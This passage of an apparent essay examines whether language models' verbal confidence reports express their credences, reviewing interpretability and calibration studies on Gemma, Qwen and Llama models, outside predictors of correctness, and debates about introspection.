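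Dennett would accept this. He says that an interpretation can be wrong, and that one sign of this is the need for ever stranger excuses to defend it. Someone who insisted that the topic-based report was the model's credence would have to explain why the model pays 95 cents for some tickets and 50 cents for others after reporting 70% for both, and why its answers to repeated questions vary so much more for the 50-cent tickets.

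A test on a real network has to control for topic, because agreement and answer probability are probably also higher on familiar topics. A report based only on the topic would then correlate with both across the whole set of questions, but not within a single topic.

The degree to which a report depends on a model's credence can vary smoothly between the clear cases. Suppose a network's report gives a weight of 30% to its credence and 70% to its average success rate on the topic. On a familiar topic where its success rate is 70%, it would report 77.5% when recall was strong and its credence was 95%, and 64% when recall was weak and its credence was 50%. The report would not depend on the credence at all if the credence's weight were zero, and would equal the credence if the weight were 100%. For someone who knows that the weight is 30%, deciding whether the report "really" expresses the credence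 adds no information.

On this view, researchers need not classify every report as either a credence or a mere estimate of correctness. They still need to say which quantity they compared a report with and find out whether the report depends on it. Developers also can't conclude from good calibration alone that a model says what it believes, because a report based only on the topic is also calibrated, yet it doesn't state what the model believes in any sense of "believes".

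## Does computing the report from the answer's activations make it track credence?

Researchers can intervene on a network's activations to find out what a confidence report depends on. A good score doesn't show whether the report depends on the model's credence. Suppose the activations behind the answer "David Fincher" also produce the report of 70%. Whether the report expresses how strongly the model believes its answer depends on the causal links between the activations, the answer and the report.

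### Three causal structures

Suppose a pupil says that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gives her confidence as 70%. In a *shared-state* structure, she compares Fincher with other directors, picks him because he has the most support, and bases her confidence on that same support. In a *common-cause* structure, her familiarity with 1990s films helps her find the answer and raises her confidence, but she would be equally confident whichever director she named. In a *fresh-evaluation* structure, she writes down the name, then considers whether it fits the question and arrives at 70%.

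If a language model had only one of these structures, two interventions would show which:

| Structure | Change the state that produced the answer, but keep the answer's text | Replace the answer, but keep the question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state | Report changes | Report stays the same |
| Common cause | Report stays the same | Report stays the same |
| Fresh evaluation | Report stays the same | Report changes |

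A real network can combine all three, in which case each intervention changes the report to some extent.

A defender of the credence view does not need the shared-state structure. A pupil who blurts out "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and immediately sees her mistake has a low credence in her answer. She gets that credence from evaluating the answer, not from whatever made her say it. So a fresh evaluation can produce a credence, provided the result also guides what the pupil says and does next.

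Sharing a state with the answer is also not enough for a report to track credence. A model's bias towards the first option in multiple-choice questions might both select option A and raise the confidence report, without being a belief about the question. The common-cause structure gives the credence view the least support. The topic-based report in the worked example is independent of the model's credence, yet it has this structure if familiarity with a topic also improves the model's answers.

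Someone who thinks the report only estimates correctness can accept any of the three structures, because each is compatible with a state that only predicts how often such answers are right. Someone who sees no sharp line between credence and other quantities can learn from the structure which quantity the report depends on, but not how far that quantity counts as credence.

### First-order and second-order confidence

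Neuroscientists make a related distinction between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence in people and animals, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. On a first-order account, confidence is a readout of the signal that drove the decision. For example, someone judging whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right gathers evidence for each direction, chooses the one with more evidence, and is confident to the extent that the evidence favours it. On a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the decision, using signals that only partly overlap with those that drove it.

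Only second-order confidence lets someone detect their own mistakes. Confidence that is just the strength of the evidence that led to a choice can be low, but it can never favour a different option. The pupil who sees that her answer, "Sydney", is wrong must be using information that did not determine that answer.

The simplest first-order hypothesis is that a language model's written confidence restates its answer probability. The second-order alternative is that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The shared-state structure is first-order, and the fresh-evaluation structure is second-order.

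### Tracing a confidence report in Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which has 62 layers. Nobody had trained it to report confidence with a proper scoring rule. They showed it trivia questions with its earlier answers and asked it to rate each answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first. Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

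They focused on the line break immediately after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the network produces the rating. Activations at the line break can depend only on earlier text, so they cannot reflect the later request for a rating. If Gemma evaluated the answer straight away and stored the result, changing those activations should change the rating. If it worked out its confidence only when asked, the line break should have no special role.

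The steering experiment supported the storage hypothesis. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers with the highest ratings and subtracted the average over 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector captured a difference in confidence, not correctness. Adding the vector at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, but mostly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

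In the patching experiment, the researchers took answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other questions. Gemma could no longer assess the answer, and its rating fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Conversely, replacing only the line break's activations with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

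These results might only mean that the line break stores the content of the answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. When they copied from an answer with a low rating to one with a high rating, the rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Both shifts exceeded the disruption caused by copying activations between answers with similar ratings.

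Finally, they traced the route of the confidence information by preventing some positions in the text from reading others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from reading the question and the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, while preventing it from reading the line break changed about 21%. Preventing the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and this block had its effect in earlier layers. So information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon.

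The information also takes other routes. With the original, longer prompt, preventing the final colon from reading the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Preventing all later text from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and letting only the line break read it still changed 40%. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the dominant but not the only mechanism in the settings they studied.

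### Evidence against a first-order readout

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's ratings restated its answer probabilities by trying to predict the ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, including the average over the answer's tokens and the value for the least likely token. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Answer probability was still slightly better than the ratings at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75. Gemma's ratings therefore left out some useful information about correctness that was available when it generated the answer.

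A second test concerns the colon just before the answer, where the activations determine the probabilities of the answer's first token. A first-order readout should therefore depend on these activations. Steering, patching or averaging them had no effect on the ratings, although a probe could still recover a little information about the ratings from them.

In terms of the table, changing the state that launched the answer left the rating unchanged, while destroying the answer's content lowered it, as we would expect if the model evaluates the answer afresh. Kumaran and colleagues similarly conclude that the ratings reflect a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

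The evidence against a shared state is weaker for the rest of the answer. Most answers have several tokens, and the activations at each one help determine the next. Steering at the first token of the answer had no effect, but steering at the last token had one. The last token is part of the answer but comes after nearly all of it, so this effect could come from either producing the answer or evaluating it.

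The experiments don't exclude a common cause either. What the network computes while reading the question could affect both the answer and the later evaluation. Sarfati and colleagues found such information in another model, an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. Probes trained on its activations at the end of the question, before it had started to reason, predicted whether its final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.76.

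Kumaran and colleagues say that the activations at the line break are the same whether Gemma writes the answer or reads it in the prompt, but this is true only if all the preceding text is the same. The preceding text differed in the rating experiment, where the prompt began by introducing an answer Gemma had given earlier. The prompt under which Gemma originally gave that answer began with the instructions about confidence. So the experiments show that Gemma evaluates an answer before it is asked for a rating, but they are less direct evidence that it does so whenever it answers a question.

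The main results also held on other question sets, in Qwen2.5-7B and, with one exception, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The exception was that averaging the activations at the line break had no effect on Magistral's ratings. Probes showed that information about confidence built up during the reasoning, so the model could probably carry it to the final colon from there instead of from the line break.

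### What the stored state might be

The swap experiment is the best evidence that the line break stores something like confidence, but a report that doesn't depend on credence could produce the same result. The topic-based report from the worked example is one such report. If the network stored that report's estimate at the line break, copying the activations there from an answer about an obscure topic to one about a familiar topic would lower the report from 70% to 40%, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

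Researchers could rule this out by restricting the swaps to questions on the same topic with similar success rates. The donor and recipient would then differ in how strongly the model recalled the answer but not in how familiar the topic was. Kumaran and colleagues matched donors and recipients only on the length of the question and the answer.

The stored state could also be a readiness to stand by the answer. In a later paper, Kumaran found that activations after the answer in two Gemma models predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The directions for commitment and correctness were roughly perpendicular. Because beliefs guide action, a readiness to commit is closer to a credence than an estimate of how often the model is right on the topic is. But it may not be a credence, since someone can also stand by an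 answer out of stubbornness.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared how much information a model's activations contain about its accuracy and about the confidence it states. Their most detailed results are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one probe to predict how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in the model's success rate, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variance in its stated confidence.

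Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but does not use this information when it produces its stated confidence.

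Perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, yet their readings are perfectly correlated. Miao and Ungar ran further tests that address this possibility. The ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy explained at most 5.6% of the variance in stated confidence. The highest correlation they found between combinations of the two sets of directions was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. So in this model, stated confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

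However, Miao and Ungar fitted the accuracy direction to outcomes, so it captures whatever in the activations best predicts success, even if the model does not use that information. The direction therefore does not measure credence, and the comparison does not show that stated confidence departs from credence.

Suppose that topic and recall in the worked example have perpendicular directions and vary equally. Strong recall raises accuracy by 60 percentage points on average, and a familiar topic raises it by 30, so a probe fitted to accuracy would give recall twice the weight of topic. A report that stated the model's credence exactly would depend on recall alone, so the cosine between its direction and the probe's would be 0.89 rather than 1.

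A cosine near 0 could arise because the report does not depend on the credence, or because the report faithfully reflects a credence that has little to do with accuracy. The second explanation is more plausible than it sounds for a small, overconfident model, and a direction fitted to outcomes cannot distinguish the two.

Another weakness is that the two probes used activations from different prompts. The accuracy prompt told the model to solve a problem, while the confidence prompt told it not to solve the problem but to rate its chance of doing so. The network is about to begin a solution at the end of the first prompt and to write a number at the end of the second, so its activations should differ somewhat. The confidence prompt also contains no answer to evaluate, so the model has to forecast its success, whereas Gemma rated answers it could see.

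When Miao and Ungar found the confidence and accuracy directions within a single prompt, the cosine between them was no longer close to 0. They used a simpler method for this, subtracting average activations for low confidence or accuracy from those for high. The cosine was +0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence. It was −0.63 with a prompt that asked the model to state its confidence and then solve the problem, so the directions were partly opposed.

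They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem must have been enough to cause the reversal. The relation between the two directions evidently depends on the request and the method, so the near-zero cosine is not a fixed property of the network.

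Miao and Ungar also steered models' stated confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding their vector raised average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. They built the vector by comparing high and low reports under eleven versions of the prompt. Most versions told the model how confident to be, including one that told it to assume it was probably wrong. The vector may therefore represent compliance with an instruction to sound cautious, in which case steering could change the model's stated confidence without changing its credence.

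They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's report towards that target. This reduced the ECE from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure doesn't use the model's credence, so it would improve calibration in the same way even if the model were certain of every answer.

### A circuit that inflates confidence

Gemma's evaluation of its answers was at least moderately accurate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a network that make it report high confidence in wrong answers. The two models studied, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each have about 3 billion parameters, and neither was trained with a proper scoring rule for confidence. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99.

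Zhao and colleagues replaced wrong answers with high ratings with the correct ones and measured how much the network's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They selected the cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered this preference, then identified the connections responsible. In the two models, about 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections were enough to reproduce over 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

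In Qwen2.5-3B, this circuit and the one that retrieves facts shared only three of their ten most important components. This small overlap is further evidence against a shared state, at least for inflated confidence in that model.

Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the wrong answer with something other than the truth. When asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, the model answered "architect". The correct answer is "politician", and the substitutes included "priest" and "board game". The table gives the average change in the preference for high numbers over low ones across all the questions in this test, where a more negative value means a larger fall:

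| Substitute for the model's wrong answer | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The ratings fell about as much for correct answers as for nonsensical ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

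This is strong evidence that the circuit estimates correctness poorly, but it isn't evidence against the circuit expressing a credence. Someone who firmly but mistakenly believes that Feilden was an architect should have high confidence in "architect" and low confidence in "politician", "priest" and "board game". Her confidence is a poor guide to the truth because her belief is false, but it still matches what she believes.

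The results could also arise if the model rates any answer highly because the answer is its own. People show a similar bias, since choosing an option tends to raise their opinion of it. The substitution test cannot distinguish this bias from credence, because the model presumably believes the answer it gave. Attributing the answer "architect" to somebody else could distinguish them. The rating should then fall if it came from the bias, but not if it expressed credence in the answer.

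Zhao and colleagues' selection of cases also limits the conclusion about truth. They set aside the wrong answers for which substituting the correct answer raised the model's confidence. When they analysed those cases separately, they found a different circuit, which shared none of its ten most important components with the first. The network as a whole therefore responds to the truth in some cases, even if the circuit for inflated confidence does not.

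Steering the ten main components reduced overconfidence considerably. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.57 to 0.02. But slightly weaker steering, which left the ECE at 0.06, gave a better Brier loss (0.146 against 0.161). Since the answers were the same, the stronger steering must have made the reports less informative about which answers were right.

### What training changes

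None of these experiments tested a model after training with a proper scoring rule. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did, using Llama-3.1-8B and factual questions. The reward for a report p was 2p − p² if the answer was correct and −p² if it was wrong. This is the RLCR reward, since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)².

Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier loss from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Average confidence fell from 87% to 40%. Reporting 36% every time would have given a Brier loss of 0.230, so the model did more than lower all its reports. In each of five question sets, the trained model's average confidence was 15 to 36 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so its reports did not depend only on which set a question came from.

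They were still some way from optimal. On TriviaQA, average confidence works out to about 48%, but 68% of the answers were correct. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, average confidence was about 44%, but 28% of the answers were correct. A report that fully used the difference between the two kinds of question would have matched average confidence to accuracy on both datasets.

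One way Guo and colleagues looked for the changes inside the network was to compare the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each token. They found by far the largest change per token at the digit that states the confidence. The probabilities of individual reasoning tokens changed little, but there were so many of these tokens that they accounted for most of the total change.

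They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activations at the confidence digit before and after training. CKA compares which examples each version of a network represents as alike and which as different, and equals 1 if the pattern is the same. It stayed close to 1 in every layer. For comparison, they trained another version of the model to write a marker partway through its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. Its parameters changed by a similar amount, but its late-layer activations diverged clearly from the original model's.

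Guo and colleagues infer from this that confidence training sharpened a structure the model already had. If so, training mainly improved the readout, which agrees with Miao and Ungar's diagnosis. The evidence is good but indirect. CKA summarises the overall pattern of activations, so it could miss a small change in one direction that strongly affects the report. Guo and colleagues also measured CKA only where the signal appears, whereas Gemma evaluated its answers earlier in the text.

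Another experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that the report draws on earlier computation. Changing the activations at the confidence digit barely disrupted the output, while changing them at random points in the reasoning disrupted it more. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because each intervention changed a single token's activations.

Other attempts at similar training have improved the readout less. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 steps of training on an RLCR-style reward, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced ECE to 0.031, so the model was capable of better-calibrated reports. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*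 found that AUROC fell during training with RLCR and two related methods.

### A better readout of what?

Suppose Guo and colleagues are right that training left Llama's internal states largely unchanged. If credences are internal states, as mentalists hold, the model's credences presumably stayed much the same. But its average report fell by 47 percentage points, so the reports before and after training cannot both have equalled its credences.

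Perhaps the model already had moderate credences, and training taught it to state them instead of writing 90% out of habit. Or perhaps it was overconfident and its original reports stated its credences accurately, but training replaced those reports with better estimates of correctness, as in the worked example. The improved score and preserved geometry fit both possibilities, because neither the score nor the geometry measures credence.

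It is easier to defend the claim that a report covaries with and causally depends on a model's credence than the claim that it equals that credence. If the network computes an evaluation of its answer and training only adjusts how it converts that evaluation into a number, the report will still depend on the evaluation. Whether the evaluation is a credence depends on what else it does in the network. Computing the report and the answer from shared activations is evidence of dependence, but a network that stored only its usual success rate on the topic could also do this.

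Kumaran and colleagues' swap experiment measured only the effect on the confidence rating, but extending it could provide a more direct test. Researchers could copy the activations from a weakly recalled answer to a strongly recalled one on the same topic, such as "Fincher" for the director of *Fight Club*, then ask the model whether Fincher directed the film. If the probability of "yes" fell along with the rating, the stored state would function partly as a credence that he did. If only the rating fell, the state would look more like information about how reliable the answer is.

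## Can an outside predictor do as well as the model itself?

A second model has no access to a first model's credence. It can use only the question, the answer if it sees one, and a history of marked answers. If it can still predict whether the first model's answers are correct as well as the first model can, a good confidence report does not require access to that credence.

Privileged information is anything in a model's activations that helps predict whether the model will be right and that an outside predictor cannot recover. An outside predictor here is one that works without the model's network, since anyone with a copy of the network could recompute its activations. Holzmann and Eulert's result on nested information implies that a report using privileged information, as well as all the information available to the outside predictor, would get a better expected score than the outside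 predictor could.

### Two models predicting each other

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this comparison in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining text, and trained each to estimate the probability that it would know the answer to a trivia question. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average estimate was 46% and B's 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's 41%. So the estimates reflected something about each model, not just the difficulty of the questions.

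The difference could have come from the marked answers each model trained on rather than from its activations. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues also trained both models on the same marked answers. In predicting A's success, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's, B had an AUROC of 0.872 and A had 0.846.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made the same comparison with much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They fine-tuned each to predict whether a named model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used the logarithmic score as the training loss and took the predictor's probability for the word "yes" as its confidence. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the named model's answer.

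| Predictor | Target | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

With the answer hidden, the two predictors have almost the same accuracy for each target. But Qwen gets about 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama about 78.3%, so always predicting a correct answer would be about as accurate. AUROC is more informative. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's on Qwen's answers and 0.006 higher on Llama's answers. Averaging each model's advantage on its own answers (0.031 for Qwen, −0.006 for Llama) cancels any general superiority of one predictor and leaves an advantage for self-prediction of just over 0.01. The same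 calculation on Kadavath and colleagues' figures also gives about 0.01. Without margins of error, we can't tell whether differences this small are noise.

When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a predictor that has the right answer can check the given answer against it. They also tested five smaller models as predictors without any fine-tuning, in case fine-tuning had obscured a model's information about itself. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five targets, and its AUROC was lowest for its own answers, at 0.79, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the other models' answers.

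### One predictor for eight models

Because self-prediction helped so little, Xiao and colleagues tried combining the records of several models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight target models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and eight more copies on one target each. All nine copies could see the targets' answers. The copy trained on all eight models did better for every target, with an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for the single-target copies, and an average accuracy of 82.9%, against 80.7%.

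One of the eight targets was Qwen3-8B itself. The general predictor had an AUROC of 0.867 for that model's answers, while the copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record had 0.835. Both predictors started from Qwen3-8B, so neither was an outsider. Adding the other seven models' records to Qwen3-8B's own therefore improved the predictions.

Most of the improvement from the pooled records was not specific to any target. When the predictors received only the letter of the chosen answer, removing the target's name from the general predictor's training lowered its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the single-target predictor's 0.810. The general predictor had mainly learned from the pooled records to judge which answers were right, almost regardless of which model gave them. A confidence estimate can therefore be very good without being about any particular model's state.

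### The agreement confound

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these can hide privileged information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In its experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model can therefore predict a target model's success fairly well by predicting its own success.

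The counts below are invented. When the outsider would answer a question correctly, it predicts that the target will too. The target has a private signal that correctly predicts the target's success 80% of the time on both kinds of question.

| Questions | Number | Outsider predicts correctly | Target predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right or both wrong | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| One right and the other wrong | 200 | 0 | 160 |
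| All questions | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

The two predictors tie overall, although the target has private information and the outsider has no information about the target except that the two are alike. Combining their predictions would test for that private information more directly. The predictions match on 680 questions and are right on 640 of those, or 94%. On the other 320, each predictor is right half the time. If both predictors are equally reliable whether they predict success or failure, either one alone gives a Brier loss of 0.16 at best, and the combination gives 0.12. The target's private signal lowers the loss even though the target alone does no better than the outsider.

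When models agree closely, there may also be very little about one model's behaviour that can't be predicted from the others. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in a model's behaviour is unexplained by other models' behaviour. For accuracy across different subjects, it was only about 4%, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have beaten an outside predictor on that test.

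### Factual recall and mathematics

To remove the confound, Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before any answer was written. A self-probe used the target's own activations, and an outside probe used another model's activations for the same question. The three main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

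On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probes beat the outside probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they seem to carry more information about questions in general.

On the disagreements, self-probes did better than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1.0. If the outside probe scored 0.50, for example, a 5% advantage would put the self-probe at 0.525. On mathematics problems, self-probes had no advantage even on the disagreements.

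Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged information about factual recall but not about mathematics. The advantage for factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model retrieving a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can read.

However, testing only on disagreements handicaps the outsider. In the invented example, the outsider got none of the 200 disagreements right, so a target that tossed a coin would have beaten it by about 100 questions without knowing anything about itself. More generally, on these questions, any sign in the outsider's activations that the outsider will succeed is also a sign that the target will fail. Ashuach and colleagues answer the objection that disagreements are unusually hard questions by pointing out that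 difficulty should hurt both probes equally, but this handicap affects only the outside probe.

The handicap probably does not explain the whole result, since it should favour self-probes in mathematics too. But the self-probes' performance suggests that there was little privileged information to find. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model as another outside model, their figures for the three main models imply AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 for the self-probes on factual disagreements, compared with 0.48 to 0.56 for the best outside probes. Using the best layer instead of the average over layers raises the self-probes' AUROCs to between 0.53 and 0.59, still not far above chance (0.50).

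Much of the information available to the probes was public. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the activations these produced. On the three factual question sets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. A confidence report could use familiarity with these words without depending on the model's credence, as the topic-based report in the worked example does.

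### What models report

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) studied models' statements instead of their activations. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. Then they chose representative models, asked each the same thing 20 times, and compared how often it said yes with the average judgement of all the models.

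The group average predicted a model's success better than the model's own answers did in six of seven comparisons, and about equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROCs were 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for the model itself. An average over many models has less noise than one model's judgement, so this alone does not rule out self-knowledge. But Moran and Whiting also found that when one model said it could answer and another of similar overall accuracy said it could not, the confident one was hardly more likely to be right.

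Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but Moran and Whiting found that many models were solving the problem before saying whether they could. They excluded these cases because they wanted to know whether models can judge their abilities without solving the problem first. A confidence report written after an answer does not have to meet that standard. A pupil who has just worked through a sum has good reason to be sure of the result, and her confidence is still a belief even though she did the work first.

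Damani and colleagues' experiments with RLCR, the training method that adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correct answers, provide a comparison for reports of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer, write an analysis of its uncertainty and state its confidence. The outsider was a separate classifier, also built from Qwen2.5-7B, which read the answers and reasoning of the version rewarded only for correctness. Damani and colleagues trained it with the logarithmic score. They also trained a probe on that version's final-layer activations. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, the training task, and the averages over six other question sets:

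| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR model's own reports | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The model's own reports were slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA, the training task, and separated right answers from wrong ones much better on other tasks. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the better results on other tasks. Reasoning about uncertainty may help. Reinforcement learning may produce more robust confidence because the model's accuracy keeps changing during training. The report may also draw on the same internal representations as the answer. Only the last reason would involve privileged information, and the experiments do not separate its effect from the other two.

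The written analysis seems to explain much of the model's advantage over the classifier. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.07. On the other question sets, its Brier loss rose from 0.21 to 0.26, almost the same as the classifier's 0.27. The model had always written an analysis during training, so skipping it may have put the model at an unfair disadvantage. But in a further experiment, 7-billion-parameter classifiers did about equally well whether or not the text they read included an analysis. A capable outside reader could apparently work out the same things from the solution.

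The comparison also involves two sets of answers, because the classifier judged a different model's answers. The two models were about equally accurate on HotpotQA, at 62% and 63%, but one model's mistakes may be easier to spot than the other's. The probe, which read the activations of the model it was judging, did worse than the classifier, which had only the text. But the probe was crude, just a weighted sum of one layer's activations, so this shows only that access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

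In mathematics, the classifier did better than the model's own reports (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). The RLCR model caught up only after preliminary training on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that models have no special insight into their own mathematics, although the two experiments are too different for one to confirm the other.

### A credence that others can predict

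A report can express a model's credence even if an outsider predicts just as well whether the model's answer is right. A friend who went to your school may know which capital cities you will hesitate over, and may guess as well as you can which ones you will get right. If you say you are 60% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that is still your degree of belief. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their credences may resemble each other as closely as their mistakes do.

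Philosophers of AI disagree about a related question, whether a model needs privileged access to introspect. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" conception, in which an accurate report counts as introspective if the internal state it describes helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and says she has a fever, her bodily state has caused an accurate report, but she has not introspected. Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation.

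The evidence that models can introspect, in the sense of having an advantage over other models in predicting their own behaviour, is mixed. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained pairs of models on the same record of one model's behaviour, and that model predicted itself better than the other did in nearly every case. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in a similar test with two 8-billion-parameter models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. All three studies tested predictions of what a model will do rather than whether its answers are correct.

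Expressing a credence may not require introspection in either sense. Someone who says it will probably rain is expressing a belief, though she is usually thinking about the clouds rather than examining her own mind. Whether a report causally depends on a credence is also a separate question from whether someone else could have produced an equally accurate number another way.

The success of outside predictors weakens one argument for the credence view, which is that training would push the report to use the credence because the credence contains information about correctness that is unavailable elsewhere. The comparisons suggest that there is little such information, at least for the models in these experiments, so a network could come close to the best score without using its credence.

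### Private information that is not a credence

Suppose a pupil is asked who directed *Fight Club* while she has a headache that nobody else knows about, and she has learned that she gets fewer answers right when her head hurts. If she lowers her reported confidence in her answer, Fincher, from 80% to 70%, her report uses privileged information and may predict her results better than her teacher can. But that information is about her headache, not about how strongly she believes the answer is Fincher. If she would still bet on Fincher at 80%, her report no longer matches the credence that guides her choices.

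A network could have many such signals. Its activations might show that a name was rare in its training data, or that it processed the question in an unusual way, and either could predict mistakes without representing doubt about the particular answer. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found for factual questions could come from such signals. They describe their evidence as correlational and suggest steering the activations to test whether the signal affects the answers.

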